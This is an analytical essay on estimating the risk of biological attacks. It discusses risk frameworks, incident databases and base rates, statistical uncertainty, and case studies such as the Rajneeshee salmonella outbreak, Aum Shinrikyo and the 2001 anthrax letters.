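# Assessing the threat of biological attack: base rates, expert judgement and the choice of which threats to prioritise

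## What does a biological threat assessment estimate?

A biological threat assessment estimates which people, groups or governments would want to use a biological weapon, which of them could, and how likely an attack is within a stated period. The weapon is either a pathogen, meaning a bacterium, virus or other organism that causes disease, or a toxin, a poison that a living thing produces. Intelligence agencies, ministries and academic researchers all write such assessments, and all have little evidence to work from. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop or possess these weapons, so a state that has a programme hides it. Individuals and groups have carried out so few attacks that one newly solved case can change the estimates.

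Governments want an estimate of the biological threat because they have to divide a budget. *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism* (Leitenberg, 2009) compares bioterrorism with the infections that patients catch in US hospitals, which kill an estimated 99,000 people a year. Bioterrorism killed no Americans in the twentieth century and had killed five in the twenty-first by 2009, all of them in the anthrax letter attacks of autumn 2001. After those attacks, the US government appropriated $64 billion for defence against biological weapons. That is a lot of money relative to the number of past deaths, but it is meant to protect against future attacks, including kinds that have never happened, and five past deaths are weak evidence about those.

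### Attacks and attackers

Specialists sort attacks by who commits them and why. Biocrime is the use of a biological agent for a personal or financial motive. Bioterrorism is its use by a non-state actor for a political, religious or ideological aim. Biological warfare is its use by a state against an enemy, which need not be another state. Koblentz (2010), in *Biosecurity Reconsidered*, gives an example of each. In the biocrime case, prosecutors charged a man from the Chicago area in 2009 with obtaining a toxin to kill his wife and collect $20 million in life insurance. In the bioterrorism case, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh made about 750 people ill in an Oregon town in 1984 to sway a local election. Koblentz's example of biological warfare took place outside a war: in 1978 Bulgaria, with Soviet help, set out to assassinate two dissidents living in the West.

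These labels depend on facts that may take years to come out. The FBI announced only in 2008 that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence institute had sent the 2001 anthrax letters, and he died before prosecutors could indict him. Until then, an analyst could not have said with confidence whether a state, a terrorist organisation or one person was responsible.

Attackers fall into four types. A lone actor is a person who acts without direction from an organisation or state, though some studies apply the term to groups of up to five. A small group is a handful of people who pool their skills without institutional support. A large organisation has money, premises and a division of labour. The usual examples are al-Qaida and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. A state has all of these resources, plus laboratories, legal cover and time.

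Capability rises along that list, but the wish to kill indiscriminately does not. Koblentz argues that states are the most able to cause mass casualties and the least interested in doing so, because they fear retaliation, doubt that the weapons will work as planned and are constrained by the norm against using them. Criminals have almost no ability or interest. Some terrorist groups have the interest, but as of 2010 none had shown the ability. The insider is an exception to this pattern, being a lone actor with a state's training and facilities. More than 14,000 people worked in high-containment laboratories in the United States in 2009, so many people had this kind of access.

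### Threat, vulnerability, consequence, risk

Analysts in this field distinguish "threat" from "risk", although the words mean nearly the same thing in ordinary speech. Threat is an adversary's intent and capability. Vulnerability is how exposed the target is, and consequence is the harm a successful attack would cause. Risk combines the likelihood of the attack with its consequence, most simply by multiplying them. For example, a 10% yearly chance of an attack that kills ten people and a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of one that kills 100,000 both come to one expected death a year. The main dispute over priorities is whether a government should treat those two risks alike.

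In the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), the public edition of a classified assessment, officials combine an attacker's intent, the attacker's capability and the target's vulnerability into one percentage, the chance that the attack happens at least once in two years. They score impact separately. They score a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event after excluding highly unlikely variants. The register gives smaller-scale chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks a likelihood of 5–25% and a "limited" impact, and medium-scale attacks the same likelihood and a "moderate" impact. The Record, a news outlet, reported a rating of 1–5% and "catastrophic" for larger ones.

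Those numbers don't isolate the biological threat, because they average several scenarios and pool four kinds of weapon. The Cabinet Office's *Smaller scale CBRN attacks*, the entry on these risks from an earlier edition, mentions two deliberate events in the UK that challenged national security, neither of them biological: the polonium poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko in 2006 and the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. The impact scale's top score for fatalities starts at 1,000 deaths, so an attack that kills 2,000 people gets the same fatality score as one that kills two million.

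Officials also have to decide which scenarios to assess. According to a paper on the method published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), a risk generally qualifies if its probability in the coming year is at least 1 in 100,000, or if there is credible evidence that attackers have the intent and capability and that the country is vulnerable. The second criterion is sensible because there may be no defensible probability for an unprecedented attack. The numerical test would be a poor filter on its own because it ignores severity. A scenario with a 1-in-200,000 chance per year of killing ten million people would fail the test, even though it carries 50 expected deaths a year.

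Leitenberg mainly criticizes American officials for presenting vulnerability as if it were threat. In July 2008 Jeffrey Runge, an assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, told Congress he would describe the current biological threat environment by what an attack might do to a city like Providence, Rhode Island. Leitenberg objects that such a scenario contains no adversary. It shows that a city would suffer badly if attacked, but not whether anyone is able or trying to attack it. He is right about the logic, but a planner could reply that vulnerability is the one quantity a government can measure at home, whereas intent can change within months.

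The components also affect one another, so estimating them separately and multiplying the results is a problem. Leitenberg quotes a 1999 message in which al-Qaida's second-in-command wrote that the group became aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept voicing concern about them. If that is accurate, public talk of vulnerability helped to create intent.

### Two ways to divide the question

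"How likely is a biological attack?" is too big to answer in one go. Leitenberg splits the assessment into four parts:

1. the status of states' offensive biological weapons programmes;
2. evidence that weapons, materials or expertise have spread from those programmes;
3. evidence that states have helped non-state actors to develop or produce biological agents;
4. the efforts of non-state actors themselves, by which he means genuine international terrorist groups.

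Separating these parts lets each be judged on its own evidence, so that confidence about one does not carry over to the others. Leitenberg's answers, as of 2009, differ a good deal in firmness. He thinks the official US counts of state programmes in earlier decades were too high, and that even the current ones rested on vague intelligence. He finds minimal spread of expertise from the programmes and no evidence whatsoever of state help to terrorists. He calls the record of terrorist groups remarkably limited.

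The scheme has no natural place for the 2001 letters. The sender was not an international terrorist group, and no state deliberately helped him. Leitenberg reasonably treats the case as an outlier among terrorist attacks, but it was also the only biological attack that had killed Americans.

Koblentz's framework classifies biological dangers by their source and by who is mainly at risk. It includes accidents and natural disease so that governments can compare them with attacks.

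| Source | Mainly a danger to states | Mainly a danger to individuals, communities and societies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States | Biological warfare against other states | Biological warfare against rebels and dissidents |
| Non-state actors (terrorists, criminals, scientists) | Bioterrorism; research that others could misuse | Biocrime; laboratory accidents |
| Nature | Pandemics | Endemic and epidemic diseases |

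Koblentz built this grid because he found the existing alternatives too coarse. A common one placed threats on a single spectrum from natural outbreaks through accidents to deliberate attacks. That spectrum hides the differences between states, terrorists and criminals, which matter because a policy that deters a government may not deter a poisoner. His grid has no cell for weapons or expertise that spread from a state's programme to another country or a terrorist group. Half of Leitenberg's list deals with this spread, so the two schemes work better together.

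The grid sorts threats without ranking them. Koblentz thinks the likelihood and consequences of nearly every threat in it are extremely difficult to estimate. He sharply criticises the usual response, which is to label a feared event "low probability, high consequence" and stop there, and calls the phrase an "analytic crutch". The label may be adequate for flagging a new danger, but it cannot guide spending for long because it fits a one-in-fifty chance as well as one in a million. He would distrust any very confident risk assessment that lacks empirical data and conceals its method. Given this much uncertainty, he advises favouring measures that help against many threats, such as better disease surveillance.

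### Base rates and the passage of years

Past events are the obvious source for a numerical estimate. A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened, per year or per person per year, in a defined set of past cases called the reference class.

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) count 18 uses or possible uses of biological weapons by states between 1915 and 2000. That is 0.21 a year over 85 years, which they round to a 20% yearly chance. They then halve this to a best guess of about 10%, because most of the 18 cases came before the Biological Weapons Convention and involved countries that no longer have programmes, and many occurred during wars between great powers, which are infrequent. The halving is a judgement call, and the estimate would also change if they excluded the merely possible uses or counted only the years since 1972.

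A rate also differs from a probability, because two events can fall in the same year. If events arrive independently at a steady average of λ a year, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−λ). The difference hardly matters at an average of 0.21 a year, which gives a 19% chance, but it does at an average of one a year, which gives 63% rather than 100%.

Planners usually care about a decade or more, so they need to convert. If the chance of an event in any one year is p, the chance of a year without it is 1 − p, and the chance of n such years in a row is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one event in n years is whatever remains:

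1 − (1 − p)^n

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a median expert forecast of a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. At that rate, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years is 1 − 0.997^10, or about 3%. Multiplying the yearly chance by the number of years is accurate enough when the chance is small and the period is short. Over a century, the formula gives 26% and multiplication gives 30%. For a 10% yearly chance, the formula gives 65% over a decade, while multiplication gives 100%.

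The formula assumes that p stays the same and that the years are independent, and neither assumption is safe here. The experts' forecast was for 2028, so extending it over a decade is an illustration and not their view. A successful attack might also inspire imitators or provoke a crackdown, which would change the next year's odds. If p changes from year to year in a known way, the analyst can multiply the separate yearly chances of no event, but usually nobody knows how p will change.

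The period an estimate covers matters as much as the percentage. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) puts the probability of a pandemic at 5–25%, the same band as the smaller CBRN attacks in the 2025 edition. But the band covers two years for attacks and five for pandemics, so the annual probability is roughly 2.5–13% for the attacks and 1–6% for the pandemic. Small probabilities are also easy to misstate. The paper that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published gives 1 in 100,000 as 0.00001%, when it is 0.001%.

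### Which event?

Most of the confusion in public arguments about biological attack comes from people changing which event they mean partway through. The probabilities of "an attack", "an attack that kills" and "an epidemic" differ enormously, but the three are easy to confuse because they sound like degrees of the same thing.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a tally of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, including hoaxes and threats, which gives a base rate of about one a year. Only one of the 42 killed anybody, so the base rate of a fatal incident is about one in 43 years, or a little over 2% a year. The tally includes no epidemic with 100,000 deaths, and the estimate of 0.3% a year for such an event comes from expert judgement. The rate for all incidents is more than 300 times higher, so anyone who combines it with the death toll of an epidemic overstates the danger by about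 that much. Most incidents kill nobody, so an analyst who looks only at the typical case will make the opposite mistake and conclude that the subject barely matters.

A forecast is of little use unless it defines the event clearly. Koblentz reports that in 2008 a US commission on weapons of mass destruction judged a biological terrorist attack more likely than not within five years. If any incident counts, including a hoax, then an average rate of one a year makes at least one in five years more than 99% likely. If the commission meant an attack with mass casualties, it was making a much stronger claim, because no terrorist group had ever carried out such an attack.

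Even carefully worded questions can differ too much for their answers to be compared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the study behind the 0.3% figure, uses the phrase "human-caused epidemic". Read literally, that covers an accidental escape from a laboratory as well as an attack. Righetti's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* starts from a 0.15% yearly chance that a lone actor deliberately causes an epidemic. The two estimates come from different methods and describe different events, so dividing one by the other doesn't give lone actors' share of the danger.

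## How many biological attacks have there been?

There were about 20 confirmed cases in the twentieth century of criminals or terrorists using or trying to use biological agents. The number rises to 180 if it includes people who only showed an interest, made threats or carried out hoaxes. Researchers compile lists of these cases from news reports, court records and other public sources. Each team decides which cases to include, and the base rate depends heavily on that decision.

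In *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, a working paper revised until 2001, Carus (1998) looked for every twentieth-century case in which someone used, acquired, threatened to use or took an interest in a biological agent. He confirmed 180 cases, excluding alleged covert operations by states. Of these, 137 were threats or hoaxes. In another 10 the perpetrators only showed an interest, and in 12 they acquired an agent but didn't use it. The other 21 were cases of use or attempted use, 16 by criminals and 5 by terrorist groups.

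Counting only the terrorist groups in this catalogue that used an agent, over the whole century, gives a rate of 0.05 a year. Counting every case from the 1990s, when 153 of the 180 took place, gives 15 a year, which is 300 times as high. Both rates have legitimate uses. A fire department that has to respond to every suspicious envelope needs the high one, while a hospital planning for casualties needs something much closer to the low one.

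### The main lists and their rules

*Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism* (Tucker, 1999) analysed a database at the Monterey Institute of International Studies with inclusion rules about as broad as Carus's. The database covers publicly known cases in which criminals or terrorists sought to acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, including hoaxes and pranks. It uses the usual definition of terrorism, which requires a political, ideological or religious goal. Tucker had 55 terrorist events involving biological agents, but he left 22 out of his detailed analysis because so much basic information was missing.

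The previous section's count of 42 bioterrorism incidents comes from Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that also listed 24 biocrimes. According to the Pandora Report's *The Gryphon Scientific Biosecurity Collection*, the US National Institutes of Health had commissioned Gryphon to weigh the risks and benefits of "gain-of-function" research, which gives pathogens new properties.

The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database is narrower, since it lists attacks and may omit plots that the police foiled or the plotters gave up. Tin and colleagues (2022), in *Bioterrorism*, searched it for attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019 and found 33, with 9 deaths and 806 injuries. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral* gives 38 for the same database and years. The two teams may have searched different editions or treated borderline cases differently. The five extra cases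 are a tiny share of the more than 200,000 terrorist attacks in the database, but they raise the rate of biological attacks by 15%.

Maryland also maintains a set of databases on CBRN weapons alone. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes the main one, which covers 593 events from 1990 to June 2024 in which non-state actors pursued or used such weapons for ideological reasons. Unlike the Global Terrorism Database, it includes plots that never became attacks. About 132 events involved a biological agent, but only 28 of the 284 attacks and attempted attacks did. Binder's team records purely criminal events in a separate, much newer database, which has 71 events, mostly from 2014 to 2023. Nine of these were biological attacks or attempted attacks.

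| List | Period | What the count includes | Biological events | Per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carus | 1900–1999 | Confirmed criminal and terrorist use | 21 | 0.2 |
| Carus | 1900–1999 | All confirmed cases, including hoaxes | 180 | 1.8 |
| Tucker | 1960–1999 | Criminal and terrorist events, including hoaxes | 121 | 3.0 |
| Gryphon, via Millett and Snyder-Beattie | 1972–2014 | Bioterrorism, including hoaxes and threats | 42 | 1.0 |
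| Gryphon, via Millett and Snyder-Beattie | 1990–2015 | Biocrimes | 24 | 1.0 |
| Tin and colleagues | 1970–2019 | Terrorist attacks | 33 | 0.7 |
| Binder | 1990–June 2024 | Ideological attacks and attempts | 28 | 0.8 |
| Binder | 1990–June 2024 | The same, plus foiled and abandoned plots | about 132 | 3.8 |

### Why the rates differ tenfold

Millett and Snyder-Beattie found published estimates of biocrime and bioterrorism ranging from 0.35 to 3.5 incidents a year. The figures in the table span a similar range, although the studies behind them often covered the same decades.

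Many recorded cases are hoaxes, which come in waves that follow the news, so a rate that includes years with many hoaxes partly measures publicity. Tucker reports that the FBI used to investigate about a dozen chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear cases a year, then opened 74 in 1997 and 181 in 1998, and that about 80% were hoaxes. The first wave of anthrax hoaxes followed heavy media coverage of a man's arrest in February 1998 over anthrax that turned out to be a harmless vaccine strain.

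Unfinished plots matter about as much, since including them multiplies Binder's count of biological events by almost five. Unfinished plots shouldn't be counted in a rate of attacks, but they are good evidence of intent, and Binder argues that failed and abandoned plots may reveal more about terrorists' capabilities than successful attacks do.

A toxin can kill the person who swallows or inhales it, but it can't spread from one person to another, so toxin cases are weak evidence about epidemics. About half of the biological events in Binder's ideological database involved a toxin, as did every biological event in the criminal one. The ideological database records no biological attack or attempt since 2011 with anything except a toxin, so the recent rate of attacks with living pathogens in that database is zero.

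Researchers also disagree about which motives count as terrorism. Carus treats a perpetrator who wants money as a criminal. *Historical Precedence and Technical Requirements of Biological Weapons Use* (Frerichs, Salerno and colleagues, 2004), a Sandia National Laboratories study, defines bioterrorism to include economic objectives as well as political and social ones. Carus lists 13 criminal cases of extortion, generally against food or grocery companies, and at least some of them could be terrorism under the Sandia definition. Many perpetrators fit neither category well. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, about 17% of the bioterrorism incidents in an earlier Maryland database involved a personal grudge, a delusion or some other idiosyncratic motive.

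Double counting is another problem, because one person who sends several letters can be recorded as one incident or as several. Combining lists can also cause it. Binder's team keeps 43 events with a suspected criminal motive in the ideological database because the target or context suggested an ideology, so anyone who adds another team's list of biocrimes to that database may count some of those events twice.

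Letters containing ricin, a plant toxin, show how the count of attacks depends on the rules for inclusion. Binder counts five toxin attacks on the US president since 2012. Four had unambiguously criminal motives, so the team left them out of the ideological database. A researcher using that database to count terrorist toxin attacks on the president will find one at most, although the people who protect the president have had to deal with five. Tucker's rules would include all five, as a mixture of criminal and terrorist events, and a list restricted to contagious agents would include none. Each count is correct under its own rule, so readers need to know the rule to interpret the count.

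### The attempts that never reach a list

The cases discussed so far all became public. Righetti, in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, counts about eight public ricin incidents in the United States this century, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some of the specialists he interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year actually set out to use ricin, over 30 times the public rate.

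The specialists' belief is an impression from interviews, and nobody outside government can check it. But the public figure of eight is almost certainly too low. Binder's criminal database alone has about 20 ricin events, most of them from a single decade. If the US share of these is the same as for the whole database, 62%, there were about 12 American cases in roughly ten years, or more than one a year. A careful search of public sources on crime therefore closes part of the gap, but the specialists still believe there are about eight times as many cases as researchers can find.

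There are good reasons to expect hidden cases. In the United States, state and local police have no general duty to report an ideologically motivated crime to the federal government once they have dealt with it, and they may prefer not to publicise it. Some plotters also switch from CBRN to conventional weapons, and will probably be recorded only as conventional attackers. In the Maryland data, plotters are known to have abandoned 32 CBRN plots, 12 of which led to a later plot with conventional weapons. Binder thinks many successful conventional attackers may have looked into CBRN weapons beforehand, though this has not been demonstrated.

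The amount of hidden activity also varies by country. The United States accounts for 21 of the 33 attacks that Tin and colleagues found, and for 35% of the 541 individuals in Maryland's database of CBRN perpetrators. Binder attributes this to the unusual openness of American courts, which seems more plausible than an unusual American interest in these weapons. Chinese authorities, by contrast, reported only two CBRN events from 1990 to 2024 apart from 22 by a single group in 1998. Their decision to publish those 22 caused the spike in the worldwide data for that year.

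Cases also come to light late, so counts for recent years are too low. Binder's team went back as far as January 2000 to look for events it had missed. Late discoveries can reverse a trend. Carus at first believed that only three of 12 terrorist cases had taken place in the 1990s, but after more research he placed 19 of 27 in that decade.

Missing attempts distort the success rate too. In the Maryland data that Righetti uses, 26 of 130 terrorist attempts to obtain a biological weapon succeeded, a rate of 20%. He warns that such databases probably over-represent successes, because successes are easier to notice. If the 130 were only a tenth of all attempts, and the missing ones all failed, the true success rate would be 26 in 1,300, or 2%.

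The total number of successes is the same either way, so correcting only the number of attempts or only the success rate gives the wrong total. An analyst who accepts that there were 1,300 attempts but keeps the published 20% success rate will expect 260 successes, ten times too many. This mistake is easy to make when the number of attempts comes from interviews and the success rate comes from a database.

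Successful attacks can also stay hidden, which is less of a worry with bombs. Carus found that virtually all bioterrorists tried to keep their use of an agent secret, often because their plan depended on the outbreak seeming natural. Several groups saw biological agents as a way to murder particular people without anyone suspecting murder. The Rajneeshees' responsibility for the Oregon outbreak became known only when the cult collapsed and members began to inform on it. The lists may therefore omit some attacks that made people ill, and nobody knows how many.

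### The margin of error on an observed rate

Even a perfect list of attacks would leave some uncertainty about their underlying rate, because attacks are few and chance affects how many fall within any period. The standard method treats attacks as a Poisson process, meaning they occur independently and at a steady average rate. If there were k attacks in T years, the best estimate of the yearly rate is k/T.

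The 95% confidence interval around that estimate has two ends. At the lower end is the rate at which k or more attacks would have had only a 2.5% chance of happening. At the upper end is the rate at which k or fewer would have had only a 2.5% chance. Both can be written with the chi-squared distribution, which any statistics program will supply:

lower limit = χ²(0.025; 2k) / 2T

upper limit = χ²(0.975; 2k + 2) / 2T

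Binder's ideological database has 28 biological attacks and attempts in 34.5 years, a rate of 0.81 a year. The 95% chi-squared interval for that count is 18.6 to 40.5 attacks, or 0.54 to 1.17 a year. For attacks of any size, chance alone therefore leaves an uncertainty of about a factor of two, which is small compared with the differences that come from using different definitions.

The interval is far wider for the single fatal bioterrorism incident on Gryphon's list. With k = 1 and T = 43, it runs from 0.0006 to 0.13 a year, or from once in about 1,700 years to once in about eight. The central estimate is a little over 2% a year, but the data are also consistent with a rate several times higher or lower.

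Both intervals are too narrow, because attacks are not independent. Tucker attributes ten failed attempts with biological agents to Aum Shinrikyo alone. If ten of Binder's 28 attacks were Aum's, at most 19 separate perpetrators were responsible for the 28. New attackers would then have appeared at a rate of at most 0.55 a year, with an interval of 0.33 to 0.86 if there were 19. Tin and colleagues' data have the same problem, since the researchers attribute most of the attacks to a single suspected perpetrator in the United States. For a forecast, it is probably better to count new attackers and separately estimate how many attacks each one carries out before the police intervene.

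The rate hasn't been steady either. Ideological CBRN events of all kinds rose quickly in the early 1990s and have generally fallen since about 2000. The last year Binder's team recorded more than ten was 2017. An analyst who thinks the decline is real could use only the recent years, but the count would be smaller and the interval wider.

### A few cases account for most of the harm

The Rajneeshees' attack in Oregon caused 751 (93%) of the 806 injuries that Tin and colleagues found over half a century. The average is 24 injuries per attack with that case included, but fewer than two across the other 32 attacks. Because one case changes the average so much, it is not a reliable guide to how many people the next attack will injure.

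Deaths are nearly as concentrated, with the 2001 anthrax letters accounting for five of the nine in the same data. But Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, counts the letters as the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, and Gryphon found no other fatal attack from 1972 to 2014. Deaths should be the easiest thing to count, but these sources disagree about which ones bioterrorists caused, unless the other four people all died in 1970 or 1971.

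Lists that leave out ordinary crime also leave out most of the people killed in biological attacks before 2001. In Tucker's data for 1960 to 1999, terrorists killed nobody with a biological agent, while criminals killed 29 people and injured 31, all in eight of the 66 criminal events. These attacks were small, but on this evidence a person with a private motive was more likely than a terrorist to kill someone.

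Carus's five terrorist users include a doubtful case, the Polish resistance. He counts it because of several reports that its members used biological agents against German forces early in the Second World War. A Polish official claimed that they had killed 200 Germans, but nobody has confirmed this. If the claim is true, that campaign killed several times as many people as all the later attacks in these lists combined.

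Millett and Snyder-Beattie summarise the record by assuming one incident a year that causes up to tens of deaths. Tens of deaths is a reasonable upper limit for a bad incident but would be far too high for a typical year, because the 66 incidents on Gryphon's two lists killed six people in total.

None of these lists extends past June 2024, so the rates above exclude cases from 2025 and 2026. Extending Binder's period to the end of 2026 with no further attacks would lower the rate from 0.81 to 0.76 a year, while five further attacks would raise it to 0.89 and 16 would push it above the top of the original interval. The estimated rate of fatal attacks is much more sensitive to new cases, since a second fatal attack would roughly double it.

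## What have lone actors and groups tried, and what held them back?

A count of biological attacks shows how rare they are, but not why. If many people have tried to make biological weapons and given up, easier biology could lead to many more attacks, but if almost nobody is interested, it will make little difference. Much of the detailed evidence comes from three cases with very different attackers: a religious commune, a wealthy cult and, if the FBI is right, one government scientist.

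### Three cases

| | Rajneeshees, 1984 | Aum Shinrikyo, early 1990s | Anthrax letters, 2001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | Keep opponents from voting in a county election | Kill opponents and bring on an apocalyptic war | On the FBI's theory, revive support for a vaccine programme by spreading fear |
| Resources | A commune of several thousand people with its own clinic | Thousands of members, businesses and large cash reserves | One person's access to a government biodefence laboratory |
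| Expertise | Medical staff | Science graduates without weapons experience | Decades of specialist work |
| Outcome | 751 people ill, no deaths, election unaffected | No known casualties from biological agents; more than 20 deaths from nerve gas | 5 people dead, 17 others ill |

The Rajneeshees were fighting their Oregon county over how much they could build, and they wanted their own candidates to win the county election in November 1984. The outbreak that autumn was a rehearsal for making voters too ill to vote, but they dropped the plan before election day. The case is good evidence that a group with ordinary medical skills can make hundreds of people ill when it doesn't need to kill them, but much weaker evidence about mass killing, which the group didn't attempt.

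Aum Shinrikyo did want to cause mass death, and it is the best test so far of what a well-funded group can do with biological weapons. Its biological attempts all failed, and it turned to nerve gas, which it released in Matsumoto in 1994 and Tokyo in 1995. Aum had far more resources than the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters but did less biological harm, which suggests that capability doesn't simply rise with resources. However, Aum may have put less effort into biological weapons than its wealth suggests, since only a few members worked on them. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, interviewed imprisoned members with several colleagues. They compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, because most groups will fail but one group's failure doesn't make the next one harmless.

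The FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters case did not need money or helpers, because his employer had provided the training and the laboratory. However, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was wrong, the culprit may not have acted alone, although anyone else would probably have needed specialist training too. The letters also contained warnings to their recipients, which suggests that the sender cared more about causing fear than about the number of deaths.

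None of these attackers had both the desire to kill many people and the skill to do it. Three cases are too few to show that this combination is rare, but Maryland's larger data set also supports this conclusion. Binder finds that non-state attackers generally lack significant chemical or biological skills, and that the pursuit of sophisticated biological agents is extremely rare and limited to crimes involving insiders.

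The evidence on education is thinner than that finding suggests. Maryland's database of perpetrators has no information on the schooling of 393 of its 541 people. Of the other 148, 105 had at least some university education, but that share may be inflated because newspapers are more likely to mention a suspect's chemistry degree than the lack of one. Twelve people in the database had plots that each killed five or more, 203 in total. All 12 had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. This shows that poisoning people can take little training, but it doesn't show that working with a pathogen is easy, because the database also covers chemical and radiological agents.

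### What the success rates measure

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a 20% success rate for biological plots, one of four rates that Righetti takes from Maryland's data. The other three cover all CBRN attempts, attempts by individuals, and attempts by individuals to obtain biological agents. The remaining figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| Perpetrator | Biological agents | Other CBRN agents | All |
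| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individuals | 10 of 48 (21%) | 11 of 34 (32%) | 21 of 82 (26%) |
| Groups, cells and unknown perpetrators | 16 of 82 (20%) | 226 of 417 (54%) | 242 of 499 (48%) |
| All | 26 of 130 (20%) | 237 of 451 (53%) | 263 of 581 (45%) |

Righetti's "success" figures probably measure how many plots reached an attack or attempted attack, so a plotter who obtained an agent but never tried to use it would count as a failure. Graphics of the Maryland data in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence, separate three stages: plot or pursuit, which includes failed attempts to acquire an agent; possession without use; and actual use. Righetti describes his successes as attempts that obtained a weapon, which should cover both possession and use. But his totals are very close to Binder's counts of attacks and attempted attacks, which are 284 of 593 events overall and 28 of about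 132 biological ones. Binder's table of ideologies also has a "success" column, calculated as attacks divided by all events.

On either reading, a release by Aum Shinrikyo that made nobody ill would still count as a success, so multiplying the number of plots by 20% will overestimate the number of harmful biological attacks. Among Binder's 284 attacks and attempts, most of them chemical, 65 are known to have killed someone with the agent and 159 appear to have injured someone. For 28 of the attacks, the public record doesn't contain enough information to give a death toll.

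In the table, organisation seems to help a lot with chemical and other agents, where groups and unknown perpetrators succeeded 54% of the time, against 32% for individuals. Surprisingly, the two rates are almost the same for biological agents. In an earlier edition of the Maryland data, lone actors even had the higher rate, with 31% of their biological events ending in a release, against 19% for formal organisations.

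These figures are not enough to conclude that a lone actor is as capable as an organisation. With only 48 attempts, the 95% interval around the individuals' 21% success rate runs from about 12% to 34%, so the data could hide a moderate difference in either direction. People also choose plots that fit their abilities. A person trying to poison a relative with a crude toxin has an easier task than a group trying to attack a city, but each counts as one biological attempt. Lone plotters who give up early may also leave no trace, which would make lone actors' success rate look higher than it is.

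That last problem probably explains some odd results elsewhere in Binder's data. Anti-abortion extremists have a success rate of 100% (22 attacks in 22 events), while right-wing extremists have a rate of 9% (two in 22). Some anti-abortion extremists presumably abandoned plots too. Researchers probably learned of the anti-abortion events because the attacks happened, and of the right-wing ones because the police made arrests.

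### Which attackers turn to biology?

McCann (2024) statistically compares individuals and groups that pursued biological weapons with ones that didn't, many of which used only conventional weapons. Case studies of biological attackers lack this comparison, so they can't show how those attackers differ from other terrorists. The study covers 1990 to 2016 and merges Maryland's CBRN events with other databases to include both kinds of actor. Its outcome variable is pursuit of biological weapons, so a plot can count even if it never led to an attack.

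McCann used logistic regression, which relates the probability p of pursuit to a set of traits x₁ to xₖ:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

The odds of pursuit are p / (1 − p). If a trait is either present or absent, having it multiplies the odds by e^b, where b is the trait's coefficient, with the other traits in the model held constant. A coefficient of 1.1 would therefore roughly triple the odds.

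An actor's type and ideology best predicted whether it pursued biological weapons. Religiously motivated groups, particularly Islamist ones, were more likely than others to do so. Pursuit was less common in countries with more ethnic divisions and in those with higher governance scores, although the strength of the relationship with governance varied with the measure used.

These results are more useful for ranking groups than for predicting attacks. About two in every 10,000 attacks in the Global Terrorism Database are biological. If a trait tripled those odds, the share would still be about six in 10,000, and an agency that investigated everyone with the trait would nearly always find nothing. The regression also doesn't supply a base rate, because the share of biological cases in a merged sample depends on how many comparison cases the researcher includes.

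McCann also couldn't put North America and lone actors into the same model, because most of the individual actors in the study were American. A trait that seems typical of lone actors may instead reflect conditions in the United States, or its unusually open courts.

Breiger (2016) raises a broader objection to regressions on CBRN attackers. Researchers usually read a coefficient, such as the one for being a lone actor, as a single estimate of that trait's effect, and Breiger doubts that this is reliable even when the data are good. The objection seems well founded for biological attacks, where the cases are few and differ greatly. For example, a single coefficient would average the effects of acting alone even though it may have made the suspect in the letters case harder to detect and may have led some would-be ricin poisoner to give up.

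A regression on pursuit also combines a group's desire for a weapon with its ability to seek one, which specialists debate separately. An ideology could predict pursuit because its followers want biological weapons more, or because its groups are larger and richer.

### Do they want to?

Almost all the specialists Righetti interviewed agreed that very few people want to start an epidemic. They disagreed about whether the number is small enough to ignore, and several thought an attempt once in a generation was plausible.

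One reason to think terrorists have little interest in biological weapons is that they usually want attention, recruits or concessions, and guns and bombs deliver these with less effort. Mass death from disease might also turn supporters away. Contagious pathogens are even less attractive to a group with a community to protect, because nobody can keep the disease from reaching that community. Righetti notes that al-Qaida and Islamic State directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and agents that do not spread from person to person.

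Plotters who give up on CBRN weapons often turn to simpler ones. Binder describes a British couple who began planning a ricin attack in 2016 but switched to a bomb. Plotters can also switch back. In 2017 an Islamic State cell in Sydney dropped a chemical plot and tried to bomb an aircraft. When that failed, it went back to planning a chemical attack, which the authorities stopped.

Insurgent groups are a stronger test of interest in biological weapons, because some have held territory and had money and years to work. At least 122 of the 284 attacks in Binder's data took place near an active insurgency, yet he finds very little sign of serious biological work by insurgents. He attributes this to their limited technical resources, and adds that they may have judged other weapons more useful. Both explanations fit the record, so we can't tell from it whether insurgents would have used biological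 weapons if the weapons had been easy to make.

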